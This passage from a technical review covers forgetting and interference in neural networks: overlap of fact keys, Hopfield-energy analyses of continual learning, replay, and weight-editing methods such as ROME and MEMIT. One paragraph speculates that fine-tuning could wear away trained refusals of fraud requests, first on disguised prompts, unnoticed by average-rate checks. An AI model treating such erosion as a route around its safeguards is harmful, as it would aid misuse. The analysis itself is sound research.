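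A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the results with invented places. Picking one of about 200 countries takes under 8 bits, so a million new facts need less than 8 million bits. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that transformers can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which comes to at least 3 billion bits for a model of this size. Even if the model was already close to full, a million random identifiers should have displaced about as much as a million names, since both sets carry the same amount of information about countries. Limited capacity could still make overlap more harmful. In a nearly full memory, correct answers score only slightly higher than the alternatives, so the same overlap would do more damage.

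The other rival account is that the model learns a habit of guessing. SFT on unknown facts rewards the model for answering questions whose answers it can't know, so it may also start guessing on questions it could have answered properly. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this account predicts equal damage from names and random identifiers, because the model didn't know the answers in either case.

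This rules out a habit of guessing that spreads to every question, but not one that spreads only to similar questions. Every random identifier starts with "Loc_", so the model could learn to guess for those and answer normally for real places. A name like Bergadena has no such marker. Kaplan and colleagues' measurements of hidden states favour interference, because the representations of old subjects move further, and rearrange relative to one another, when the new names are similar. A habit of guessing also doesn't obviously explain why a model would lose a correct answer it already had. Training the model to reply "I don't know" for the name-like places could separate the two accounts more clearly, because it would not reward guessing but would still write to overlapping keys.

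Forgetting can also be predicted from gradients. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares the gradient of each known fact with those of the new facts, and reports that forgetting is concentrated among the known facts whose gradients most strongly oppose the new ones. This is closely related to the overlap rule, because in an outer-product memory the inner product of two facts' gradients is their key overlap times a factor that measures whether their answers pull in the same direction. Gradient similarity therefore also captures conflict between answers, and it doesn't require choosing a layer at which to read the keys. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) finds simple patterns in which training examples cause which others to be forgotten, and uses them to predict forgetting on new tasks without relying on a theory of storage.

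### From facts to politeness

All these experiments concern facts with a subject and a short answer. For each fact, Kaplan and colleagues read the key from the last token of the subject's name. To apply the overlap rule to a behaviour such as politeness, one would first have to decide what the key is. A polite model is polite in response to almost any prompt, so the key would have to be a collection of hidden states from a chosen set of prompts, positions and layers.

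For a behaviour such as politeness, the answer also needs a definition, because there are many polite ways to decline an invitation and no single token whose logit one could track. One option is to write a polite and a curt reply to each prompt and use the difference in their log-probabilities as the margin. The result would depend on who wrote the replies, and one would still have to decide how small the margin can get before the model no longer counts as polite.

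The forgetting law would probably need to change too. With facts, the new answers vary, so the pushes point in random directions, and 10,000 equal pushes add up to only about 100 times one push. If the new training data are consistently a little curter than the model, the pushes all point the same way and add up to 10,000 times one push, at least until the model has adapted to the new style. The average push, which Kaplan and colleagues could leave out of their simplified law, would then matter far more than the random part. A data set that overlaps little with the relevant prompts could still weaken politeness, and one that overlaps a lot could strengthen it if its replies are more polite than the model's.

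## Isolated and clustered memories: which are lost first

Similar memories protect a memory when they support the same answer but damage it when they support a different one, so two opposite predictions about isolated memories can both be right. Learning new facts does the most damage to old facts about similar subjects, which suggests that isolated facts are the safest. An argument from the Hopfield energy implies that isolated memories are lost first.

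### Forgetting as a rise in energy

Takeda, Oizumi and Karakida (2026), in *Continual Learning in Modern Hopfield Networks with an Application to Diffusion Models*, start from the log-sum-exp energy. Suppose a network first stores a set of patterns $X$ and later stores a different set $X'$. An old memory $\xi$ was a resting state in the first landscape. Its forgetting is how much higher it lies in the second:

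$$\Delta E(\xi)=E(\xi\mid X')-E(\xi\mid X).$$

Takeda and colleagues call this intrinsic forgetting because it would occur even in a model that learned the new set perfectly. The analysis compares two finished landscapes and does not cover how training gets from one to the other.

The model has a cluster of $N$ unit-length patterns, in which every pair has the same cosine similarity $c$, and one outlier pattern at right angles to all of them. The new set is the same $N+1$ patterns after a small random rotation, which leaves their similarities to one another unchanged. The whole collection therefore drifts, and no new memory competes with the old ones.

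Rotating the patterns one way has the same effect on the energy as rotating the state the other way. One can therefore stay in the old landscape, move the state slightly away from its resting place and see how far the energy rises. The slope there is zero, so the rise depends on the curvature, which the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) describes:

$$H=I-\beta\Big(\sum_i p_i\,x_ix_i^{\top}-\xi\xi^{\top}\Big),$$

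where $p_i$ is the softmax weight on pattern $i$ at the resting state. The identity matrix $I$ comes from the quadratic term of the energy and curves upwards equally in every direction. The bracket measures how widely the patterns spread, counting each by its weight. If one pattern has nearly all the weight, the bracket is close to zero and the well is steep on every side. If neighbours have some of the weight, the well is flatter in the directions that lead towards them.

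Averaged over random rotations of size $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, the rise is approximately

$$\Delta E\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\Big[(d-1)-\sum_j\eta_j(1-\alpha_j)\big(2(d-1)+\beta(1+\alpha_j)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta_j$ is the weight on each other pattern and $\alpha_j$ is its cosine similarity to the memory. Every neighbour with some weight reduces the rise. At the outlier, each other pattern has a weight of about $e^{-\beta}$. At a cluster member, each of the other members has about $e^{-\beta(1-c)}$, which is $e^{\beta c}$ times as much. Takeda and colleagues therefore prove that the outlier's energy rises more, provided that $c$ is between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is much larger than $\ln N$.

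The same weights also lower the energy of the resting state before anything changes. An isolated memory therefore starts with higher energy and a sharper well, and its starting energy predicts how much it will lose.

### A gap of about a tenth

One of the paper's settings has 12 cluster patterns in 50 dimensions, with $c=0.35$, $\beta=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. A rotation of this size turns each pattern by about 14 degrees. With no other patterns nearby, the energy would rise by 0.0306. The formula above gives:

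| | Outlier | Cluster member |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax weight on other patterns | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Amount subtracted from $d-1=49$ | 0.43 | 4.33 |
| Energy rise | 0.0304 | 0.0279 |

Nearly all of the rise comes from the memory's own pattern moving away, which affects isolated and clustered memories equally. The neighbours reduce the cluster member's rise by only about 8%. The formula keeps only the leading terms, which understate the neighbours' weight at $\beta=8$. Solving for the resting states numerically gives a rise of about 0.0267 for the cluster member, which widens the gap to 12%.

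The gap shrinks quickly as $\beta$ grows, because the neighbours lose their weight. The same formula gives a gap of about 2% at $\beta=10$ and 0.05% at $\beta=16$. The theorem is therefore most reliable where the effect is almost too small to matter. With these 12 patterns, a cluster member has its own resting state only if $\beta$ is above roughly 7.4. Below that, the members merge into a shared state near their average. The setting $\beta=8$ is just above this threshold, so the neighbours help noticeably only when the memory is close to merging with them.

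The order reverses if $c$ is negative. The cluster members then point slightly away from one another, so the outlier, at right angles to all of them, has the closer neighbours and loses less. At $c=0$ the cluster is a set of unrelated patterns, and the two rises are equal to leading order.

Takeda and colleagues checked the order with 2,000 smaller random rotations, of size 0.02, which reduce both rises but leave their ratio the same. The outlier again lost more. It also lost more in a Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic version of the network, trained on the patterns.

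### A steep well can still be wide

The paper describes isolated memories as sitting in "sharp" basins and clustered ones in "broad" basins. These words refer to the curvature at the bottom of the well, not the distance to its edge. The separation results for attention suggest that isolated memories have more distant edges, since a pattern far from other patterns has more room around it. In the setting above, the outlier is 0.71 from the midpoint between it and its nearest neighbour, while a cluster member is 0.57 from the equivalent midpoint. These midpoints only roughly mark the edges of the state basins, but they suggest that the outlier's well is wider as well as steeper.

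A rise in energy therefore doesn't mean that recall has failed. After a 14-degree rotation, a network that starts from the old outlier will probably settle on the rotated outlier, which is still very similar. A network that starts from an old cluster member needs a smaller shift to end up at a neighbouring memory instead. The outlier may be safer when the aim is only to identify which memory it was, even though slightly more of its exact old vector has been lost.

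### Tests on image models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. If it learns a finite set of images perfectly, the noisy versions of each image form a bell curve around it. The negative logarithm of a sum of bell curves is the log-sum-exp energy when all the patterns have the same length. Ambrogioni's *In search of dispersed memories* (2023) established this link between diffusion models and modern Hopfield networks. For common kinds of diffusion, the link holds only as the noise becomes small.

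Takeda and colleagues tested their prediction on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 25,000 pictures of birds, cats, deer, dogs and horses, then on 25,000 pictures of aeroplanes, cars, frogs, ships and trucks. Between the two stages, they calculated the Hopfield energy of each picture in the first set, using that whole set as the stored patterns. After the second stage, they added noise to each of these pictures, had the model restore it and measured the squared error.

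Pictures with higher energy had larger errors. The same pattern appeared in a model of about 45 million parameters trained from scratch directly on pixels. It appeared again when the second task used handwritten digits rotated by 30 degrees, which is closer to the rotation in the theorem. Pictures whose energy rose more steeply under small random changes also had larger errors. Takeda and colleagues plot these relationships but give no correlation coefficients in the text, so it is hard to say how much of the variation in error the energy explains.

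The error score is also an imperfect measure of forgetting, since it shows how badly the model restores a picture after the second task, not how much worse the model has become at restoring it. An unusual picture may have been hard to restore even before the second task. Subtracting each picture's error after the first task would separate forgetting from initial difficulty.

The CIFAR-10 test also differs from the theorem, in which the memory's neighbours move but stay in the stored set. The test's second task contains no animals except frogs, so most of the neighbours are gone. Takeda and colleagues also calculate the energy from the training set without using the trained weights, so it is a property of the pictures and may largely measure how typical each one is. A model could restore typical pictures better for reasons unrelated to wells.

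All these tests used image models. None of them involved a language model, let alone a behaviour such as refusing a request.

### Replaying old examples

Replay means mixing some old examples into the new training data, and it gives a cleaner test, because it compares the same pictures with and without protection. Takeda and colleagues prove that replaying a pattern $r$ reduces the energy rise at a memory $k$ by about

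$$\frac{p_{r\mid k}}{1+p_{r\mid k}}\;\Delta E_k,$$

where $p_{r\mid k}$ is the softmax weight on $r$ at that memory. This leaves out the drop in energy that comes merely from storing a pattern twice. A memory has nearly all the weight at its own resting state, so replaying it undoes about half of its own rise. In the 12-pattern example, replaying a cluster member helps each of its neighbours only about 1% as much as it helps itself, and replay across the gap between cluster and outlier does almost nothing.

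The outlier gains the most from its own replay, so the paper suggests replaying high-energy examples first. But replaying a cluster member also helps its 11 neighbours a little. Summed over all 13 memories, the formulas give a saving of about 0.015 whether one replays the outlier or a cluster member. The theory therefore indicates which memories a replayed example will protect, but is much less useful for predicting which choice reduces overall forgetting most.

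In the image experiments, the researchers added 5,000 old pictures to the 25,000 new ones. Replaying the highest-energy pictures produced a large improvement in a narrow range of high-energy pictures, while replaying the lowest-energy ones produced a smaller improvement over a wider range. In the pixel-based model, the total improvement was largest with high-energy replay, followed by random replay and then low-energy replay. These results support the idea that replaying a picture mainly protects similar pictures, though one would expect that without any energy function.

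Related evidence comes from *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024), in which McAlister, Robins and Szymanski trained dense associative memories to classify handwritten digits in five successive tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. They varied the power $n$ in the energy, where a higher power makes the wells steeper. Without protection against forgetting, the average score over all five tasks fell from 0.37 at $n=2$ to 0.28 at $n=20$. A network that was perfect on the last task and guessed on the other four would score about 0.28, so the steepest network had forgotten nearly everything from the first four tasks.

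When McAlister and colleagues replayed 5% of the old examples, the scores rose to 0.82 and 0.86, and the steepest network was now slightly ahead. Steep memories were thus easier to lose, but replay protected them well, which fits the replay result above. However, McAlister and colleagues attribute the faster forgetting to faster learning at higher powers, so curvature may not be the direct cause. Their tasks also had nothing in common, so the experiment can't show whether similar neighbours help.

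### Supporting and competing neighbours

In a Hopfield network, a stored pattern is both the cue and the answer, so patterns that are similar as cues are also similar as answers. A memory's neighbours therefore almost always support most of its content. But a store of facts has separate vectors for keys and answers, so Milan and the invented town of Bergadena can have similar keys and be in different countries.

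In the outer-product memory that Kaplan and colleagues use, key overlap determines how strongly a new fact affects an old one, and the answers determine whether it strengthens or weakens the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece cut Italy's lead over Greece for Milan by 0.7. If Bergadena is in Italy instead, the same training step, with the same keys and overlap, raises Milan's logit for Italy by 0.47 and lowers its logit for Greece by 0.23, so Italy's lead grows by 0.7.

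Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked out both kinds of similarity in a linear network that learns two tasks in turn. The feature similarity $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the tasks' input features, and the readout similarity $\rho_b$ is the correlation between the answers they require. On average, how well the network retains the first task is

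$$R=1-\rho_a^2\big(\rho_a^2-2\rho_a\rho_b+1\big).$$

A value of 1 means that nothing is lost, and 0 means that the network does no better on the first task than it did before any training.

| Input features | Required answers | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 |
| Same | Half correlated | 0 |
| Same | Unrelated | −1 |
| Half correlated | Same | 0.94 |
| Half correlated | Unrelated | 0.69 |
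| Unrelated | Any | 1 |

Retention can be negative because the network gives confident but unrelated answers, which are further from the truth than no answer. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) gives a simple example of tasks with the same features but different answers. The network first learns to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, then into those up to 4 and those above 4. The same strokes matter in both tasks, but 3 and 4 belong to different classes in the first task and the same class in the second.

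Hiratani also tested the prediction on handwritten digits. Retention of the first task stayed high when the second task scrambled the input pixels, but fell below the untrained level when the second task changed the answers. Isolated memories are therefore fairly safe in this model, while a close neighbour can be either harmless or very damaging.

Trained classifiers show a similar contrast. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained networks on half of a data set, continued training on the other half and recorded when the networks permanently forgot each example from the first half. The networks quickly forgot examples with deliberately wrong labels, which have many neighbours with a competing answer, but were slow to forget rare, correctly labelled examples, which have few neighbours. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the time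 of forgetting identified the mislabelled pictures with an AUC of 0.94.

To study rarity alone, Maini and colleagues built a data set in which some subgroups had 500 examples and others as few as 32. Subgroup size was only weakly related to how soon the network forgot a subgroup's examples. However, their analysis of linear models predicts that rare examples are eventually forgotten if training continues long enough. So isolation does make memories easier to lose, as the energy argument suggests, but in these experiments contradiction had a much larger effect.

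### Behaviours with many consistent examples

Neighbouring memories in a cluster reinforce what they share and blur what distinguishes them, until at low $\beta$ only their average is left. This would be a serious loss for a set of facts, which depend on their details. But a behaviour such as declining politely would lose little if the model forgot the individual training examples, because most of what matters is what those examples share.

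Suppose developers train a model to refuse requests for help with fraud, using thousands of varied prompts and consistent refusals. If later training only makes the model's hidden states drift, then under the energy argument, refusals should last longest on typical prompts, where many examples support them. They should weaken first on unusual prompts, such as a request disguised as a bookkeeping exercise, if the original training contained few similar ones. Developers could miss this loss if they measure only the average refusal rate, because most test prompts are typical.

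If the later data instead contain similar prompts with helpful answers, having many old refusal examples protects the refusals much less. Those examples may have given refusals a large answer margin, which takes longer to overcome, but the model is no longer training on them. Because the prompts are similar, the old examples once reinforced one another, but now each contrary example weakens all of those refusals. Refusals on typical prompts could then be lost first, while an isolated refusal on an unrelated subject survives. Replaying some of the old refusals would restore part of the reinforcement.

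The two cases predict opposite orders of loss for the same behaviour. One can tell which case applies before training by comparing the new answers with the old ones on similar prompts. Key overlap or Hopfield energy alone isn't enough, because neither depends on whether the answers agree.

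## Editing single facts directly in the weights

Locate-and-edit methods calculate a weight change that replaces one chosen fact, such as which country Milan is in, and disturbs the rest as little as possible. Fine-tuning changes old facts as a side effect. Locate-and-edit methods treat an MLP matrix as an outer-product memory, so they test that view more directly than fine-tuning does. They could also show whether some facts are harder to edit than others, as expected if those facts sat in deeper basins.

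### Finding a matrix to edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored one hidden state at a time to its original value and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

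Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle-layer hidden state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the outputs of about ten neighbouring MLPs at that token recovered 6.6 points, while doing the same for attention recovered 1.6. Meng, Bau and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

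ROME treats the second of the MLP's two matrices, $W$, as the memory, and the vector that $W$ multiplies as the key. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, each key has 16,384 numbers and each output has 4,096. The output can carry many properties of the subject at once, and later attention layers pick out the one needed to answer the question.

### Deriving the update

ROME assumes that pre-training has already fitted $W$ to the old facts as well as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the old keys and the columns of $V$ their outputs. The $W$ with the smallest squared error $\lVert WK-V\rVert^2$ satisfies

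$$WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}.$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ has to return a chosen output $v_*$ for a chosen key $k_*$, and otherwise fit the old facts as well as it can:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \tfrac12\lVert \hat WK-V\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk_*=v_*.$$

A Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector $\Lambda$, builds the constraint into the minimisation. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\hat WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Subtracting the first equation removes $V$, which nobody knows. With $C=KK^{\top}$, the result is

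$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ is the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean, which Meng, Bau and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Directions that many keys share have a large covariance, and a change along them would disturb many old facts. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ therefore moves the edit towards directions that few other keys share.

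Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what the edit does to any other key $k_j$. Its output changes by $p_j\,(v_*-Wk_*)$, where

$$p_j=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

This is the key overlap from the fine-tuning results, except that it gives less weight to directions that many keys share.

### Moving Milan to Greece

Suppose we want a model to answer "Greece" to "Milan is in the country of". ROME first computes a key for Milan by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Milan" and averaging the keys at the last token of the name.

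Next it finds the output $v_*$. With the weights fixed, it replaces the MLP's output at "Milan" with a trial vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model predicts "Greece". A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Milan is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats Milan as a city. It then uses the formula for $\hat W$ to write the pair into the matrix.

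An example with two-component keys shows the role of the covariance. All place names have a similar first component, and the second distinguishes them. Let Milan's key be $(2,1)$, Turin's $(2,0.5)$ and Lagos's $(2,-0.4)$, and let the covariance be ten times as large in the first direction as in the second. If the edit ignored the covariance, Turin would receive 90% of Milan's change and Lagos 72%. With the covariance, Turin receives 64% and Lagos nothing. The shared component no longer spreads the edit to every city, but the model could still place Turin in Greece if its margin for Italy is small.

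### Thousands of edits at once

ROME's constraint covers one fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the derivation to many edits and called the method MEMIT. Instead of requiring each new output exactly, it minimises the squared error over the old and new facts together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two methods. If $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ holds the gaps between the desired and current outputs, MEMIT adds

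$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

Here $C_0$ is the covariance of the old keys multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the method protects old facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J it edits six layers, and each supplies about a sixth of the change.

A single edit moves the output a fraction $s/(1+s)$ of the way to its target, where $s=k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k$. Two edits with the same key and gaps $r_1$ and $r_2$ to their targets move the output by $(r_1+r_2)\,s/(1+2s)$, which is at most the average of the two gaps. The method should therefore do badly when several new facts share a subject.

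Both papers use CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 facts with false replacement answers. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one. The neighbourhood score tests whether facts about similar subjects stay correct. After one ROME edit to GPT-J, 99.9% of edits succeeded on the original prompt and 99.1% on paraphrases, while the neighbourhood score fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. With 10,000 edits, the results in GPT-J were:

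| Method | Edits that succeed | Success on paraphrases | Neighbouring facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |

ROME's scores are those expected from ranking the old and new answers at random. ROME had begun to get worse at 32 edits. The fine-tuned model scored well on its edits but generated badly repetitive text.

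### Edits spill over to similar keys

The memory model predicts that an edit will affect subjects with overlapping keys more than unrelated ones. Meng, Bau and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbouring subjects because they expected them to be close to the edited subject inside the model. In GPT-2 XL, one ROME edit lowered the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 75.4%, while accuracy on randomly chosen facts from another data set, zsRE, stayed at 24.2%. The two tests use different scoring, so the results only weakly support the prediction.

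Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer cut the neighbourhood score much further, to 40.4% in GPT-2 XL and 10.3% in GPT-J. A plain gradient step changes the weights along the key itself, without correcting for covariance, so the two-city example suggests it should affect other facts more. Limiting the size of each weight change kept GPT-J's score at 78.6%, but only 47.9% of the edits worked on paraphrases.

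Hu, Cao and colleagues measured $p_j$ for every pair among 128 facts in 11 models. Most values were close to zero, but a few were very large, and larger models had less overlap. In GPT-J's first layer, the value was 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Editing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer makes the model give French for Bukovsky too. The names in each pair end in the same characters, and the first layer has done little to combine the last token with the words before it, so this overlap probably reflects spelling more than meaning.

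In the clearest test, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025, *MEMIT-Merge*) made 100 edits at once, either on 100 different subjects or all on one invented person, John Smith, with the same relations and answers in both sets. They also tried finding one joint output for all the facts about a subject, which removes the conflict between targets.

| Model | Different subjects | One subject | One subject, joint output |
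|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

Fine-tuning did about equally well on both sets, so the facts about John Smith were harder for a method that looks them all up with the same key, but not harder to learn in general. In a further test on the smallest model, Dong and colleagues varied the distance between keys, and edits succeeded less often as the keys got closer. One can measure this distance before editing.

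### Damage builds up

Over successive edits, the changes $p_j(v_*-Wk_*)$ add up for every old fact and every earlier edit. ROME estimates its covariance from ordinary text and does not specially protect earlier edits. MEMIT avoids part of this problem when it makes all its edits together, because the term $K_1K_1^{\top}$ includes every new key.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested MEMIT without that advantage, editing GPT-J one fact at a time from a sample of 2,000 CounterFact facts. The neighbourhood score fell continuously, as it had with ROME. The model forgot almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT, and was more vulnerable to being disabled by a single edit. The sum of many small overlaps explains the steady decline but not a sudden failure. Sudden failure may be more likely with ROME because it has to reach its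 target exactly, however large a weight change this takes, while MEMIT can stop short.

Hu, Cao and colleagues call overlap between keys the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. Their derivation shows that the damage would vanish if no keys overlapped, but measuring overlap in unedited models doesn't show how much of the damage overlap causes. Changes towards unrelated answers should also partly cancel, as they do in fine-tuning.

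A later method, AlphaEdit, confines each edit to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. It projects the weight change so that a sample of old keys gives almost the same outputs as before. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compares it with MEMIT at 10,000 edits. On zsRE, which requires the model to produce the new answer, AlphaEdit succeeded on 84.3% of edits in Llama 2 7B and MEMIT on 48.6%. In GPT-J, MEMIT did better, with 96.6% against AlphaEdit's 89.8%. Confining edits this way can therefore help a great deal, but it doesn't always make more edits succeed.

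### Where a fact sits and where to edit it

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where models store facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, edited each one at several layers, and checked whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found the fact.

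Edit success depended on the choice of layer and hardly at all on the tracing results. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well when the tracing effect was strong, with a correlation of $-0.13$. Except at the last layer, ROME scored above 96% on average at all the layers tested, even those where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

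Scores this close to the maximum leave little variation within a layer to explain. But Hase and colleagues also found almost no relationship between where a fact seemed to be stored and how well edits there worked when they tried other editing methods, other measures of success and another way of locating facts. The relationship was strongest when they forced the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which copies the set-up of causal tracing. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer did.

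Their explanation is that each layer adds to the same running sum, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. An edit can therefore succeed without changing the weights where the model originally stored the fact. This makes a successful edit weaker evidence that the fact's own basin has been reshaped, because the old association may still be in the weights, overridden by a stronger signal.

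### When the question changes

The standard scores can make an edit look more complete than it is. On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new answer, such as "Greece", becomes more likely than the old one, "Italy", even if the model would answer "Spain". After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2, Cheng and colleagues found a success rate of 87.0% on CounterFact and 48.6% on zsRE. The two sets contain different facts, but they think zsRE's stricter scoring is a likely reason for differences of this kind.

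Adding text to the prompt can raise the CounterFact score without an edit. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) put "Do not think of Guam" before a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location, and did the same for every other fact, using its false answer. The false answers became more probable than the true ones much more often, and repeating the sentence strengthened the effect. So a change in the score for one prompt doesn't show that the model will give the new answer in ordinary conversation, where other text surrounds the question.

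Paraphrases are a milder test. Dong and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits about different subjects, and the edits succeeded 99–100% of the time on the original wording. They succeeded on paraphrases 77% of the time in GPT-J and Qwen2.5-1.5B, 84% in Qwen2.5-7B and 91% in Llama 3 8B.

Questions that need several steps are harder because they may never activate the edited key. After the edit to Milan, the question "Which country is the La Scala opera house in?" doesn't contain the word "Milan". The model may have stored "Italy" for La Scala separately, and the formula for $\hat W$ leaves that answer unchanged unless the two keys overlap. Reversing a fact causes the same difficulty. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues note that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require separate edits.

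*TANSAR* (Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which edits often failed to carry over to logically dependent facts and multi-step questions. In their own experiments, the researchers stored edited facts in a memory outside the language model's weights. With Hopfield retrieval, 24% of answers to multi-step questions contained contradictions when the old facts remained in the memory, and none did when the researchers deleted them. A language model's weights, however, have no separate entry to delete, and the results from Hase and colleagues suggest that parts of the old fact may lie in layers that the edit doesn't change.

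Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, found that an edit carries over better to a related fact when the gradients of the original and related facts have higher cosine similarity. This held across several models and editing methods, so the similarity can help predict which consequences of an edit will follow. When edits failed to carry over to negated statements or other languages, the similarity was often very low. An edit that moves Milan out of Italy therefore has to overlap with La Scala for the model to stay consistent, but any overlap with Turin produces an error. Editing methods that reduce all overlap should protect Turin but leave La Scala in Italy.

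### Whether edits survive later training

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared the retention of 50 edited facts with that of 100 facts learned in pre-training. They edited GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it on web text, factual statements, film-review classification or instructions, excluding texts that shared important words with the tested facts. Edited facts generally disappeared more often than pre-trained ones. Editing reduced recall of the pre-trained facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed during fine-tuning.

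Confidence alone did not determine how long facts lasted. After ROME edits, the model initially gave the new answers a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the right answers to pre-trained facts, yet the edited facts were lost sooner. The memorised codes showed a similar mismatch between answer margin and tolerance of noise. Wen and Zhang suggest that pre-trained facts last because the model learned them from many different sentences and stored them across many layers, whereas an edit depends on one or a few layers and often on a single wording.

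Their experiments with frozen layers support the idea that edits are more concentrated than pre-trained facts. When they edited layer 10 and then fine-tuned only five neighbouring layers, recall of edited facts fell most if layer 10 was in the middle of the group. When they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40 of 48, edited facts survived as well as pre-trained ones. Recall of pre-trained facts hardly depended on which layers they fine-tuned.

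Cheng and colleagues tested many more edits by fine-tuning several edited models on commonsense questions. After 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE, full fine-tuning lowered edit success from 99.1% to 98.0% in GPT-J but from 86.0% to 22.7% in Llama 2. Differences in how far the weights moved could explain much of this gap. Under LoRA fine-tuning, AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 93.3% to 58.0%, while MEMIT's fell from 86.0% to 76.3%.

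Their explanation is that fine-tuning can freely overwrite directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. This seems doubtful, because a gradient step on a matrix writes only along the keys that the training text produces. If those keys also have no component in the unused directions, the step does not change what is stored there. Another possibility is that training earlier layers shifts the edited subject's key. If only 0.1 of Milan's key lies in the unused direction, the edit depends entirely on that component, and a shift of 0.05 can remove half its effect.

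Cheng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only the unedited layers of Llama 2 erased more edits than fine-tuning all layers, which would conflict with Wen and Zhang's results. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, success was 60.3% when only the unedited layers were fine-tuned and 90.6% when all layers were. But the paper gives the same 90.6% elsewhere for GPT-2 XL fine-tuned with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, and the corresponding figure for Llama 2 is 56.9%. If the paper mixed up the two models, fine-tuning only the unedited layers did not erase more edits than fine-tuning all layers.

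### Are some facts in deeper basins?

If the original fact still had its own basin and the edit only pushed the model out of it, removing the edit should bring the original answer back. Wen and Zhang rarely saw this. In one example, they changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. After the edit, the model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2%. After two passes of fine-tuning on unrelated web text, its top three answers were Intel, Nokia and Google. These are all technology companies, but the model had lost both the old fact and the new one. Cheng and colleagues saw similar replacements, such as "London" where the original answer was "Paris" and the edited one was "Philadelphia".

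ROME makes each weight change as large as the edit needs, so the high success rates of single edits don't show that all facts have equally shallow basins. A fact in a deeper basin might need a larger change. A better measure of resistance would be the smallest weight change that replaces the answer, compared across facts on the same matrix. One could then test whether the size of that change depends on the original answer margin or on how many different sentences support the fact.

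Some differences between facts are visible before editing, but they don't yet provide a general measure of resistance. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. In examples that Cheng and colleagues examined by hand, edits to common answers such as "English" tended to survive fine-tuning, while edits to rare answers such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to disappear. The edits that disappeared had also changed the hidden states less when first made, but this comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind.

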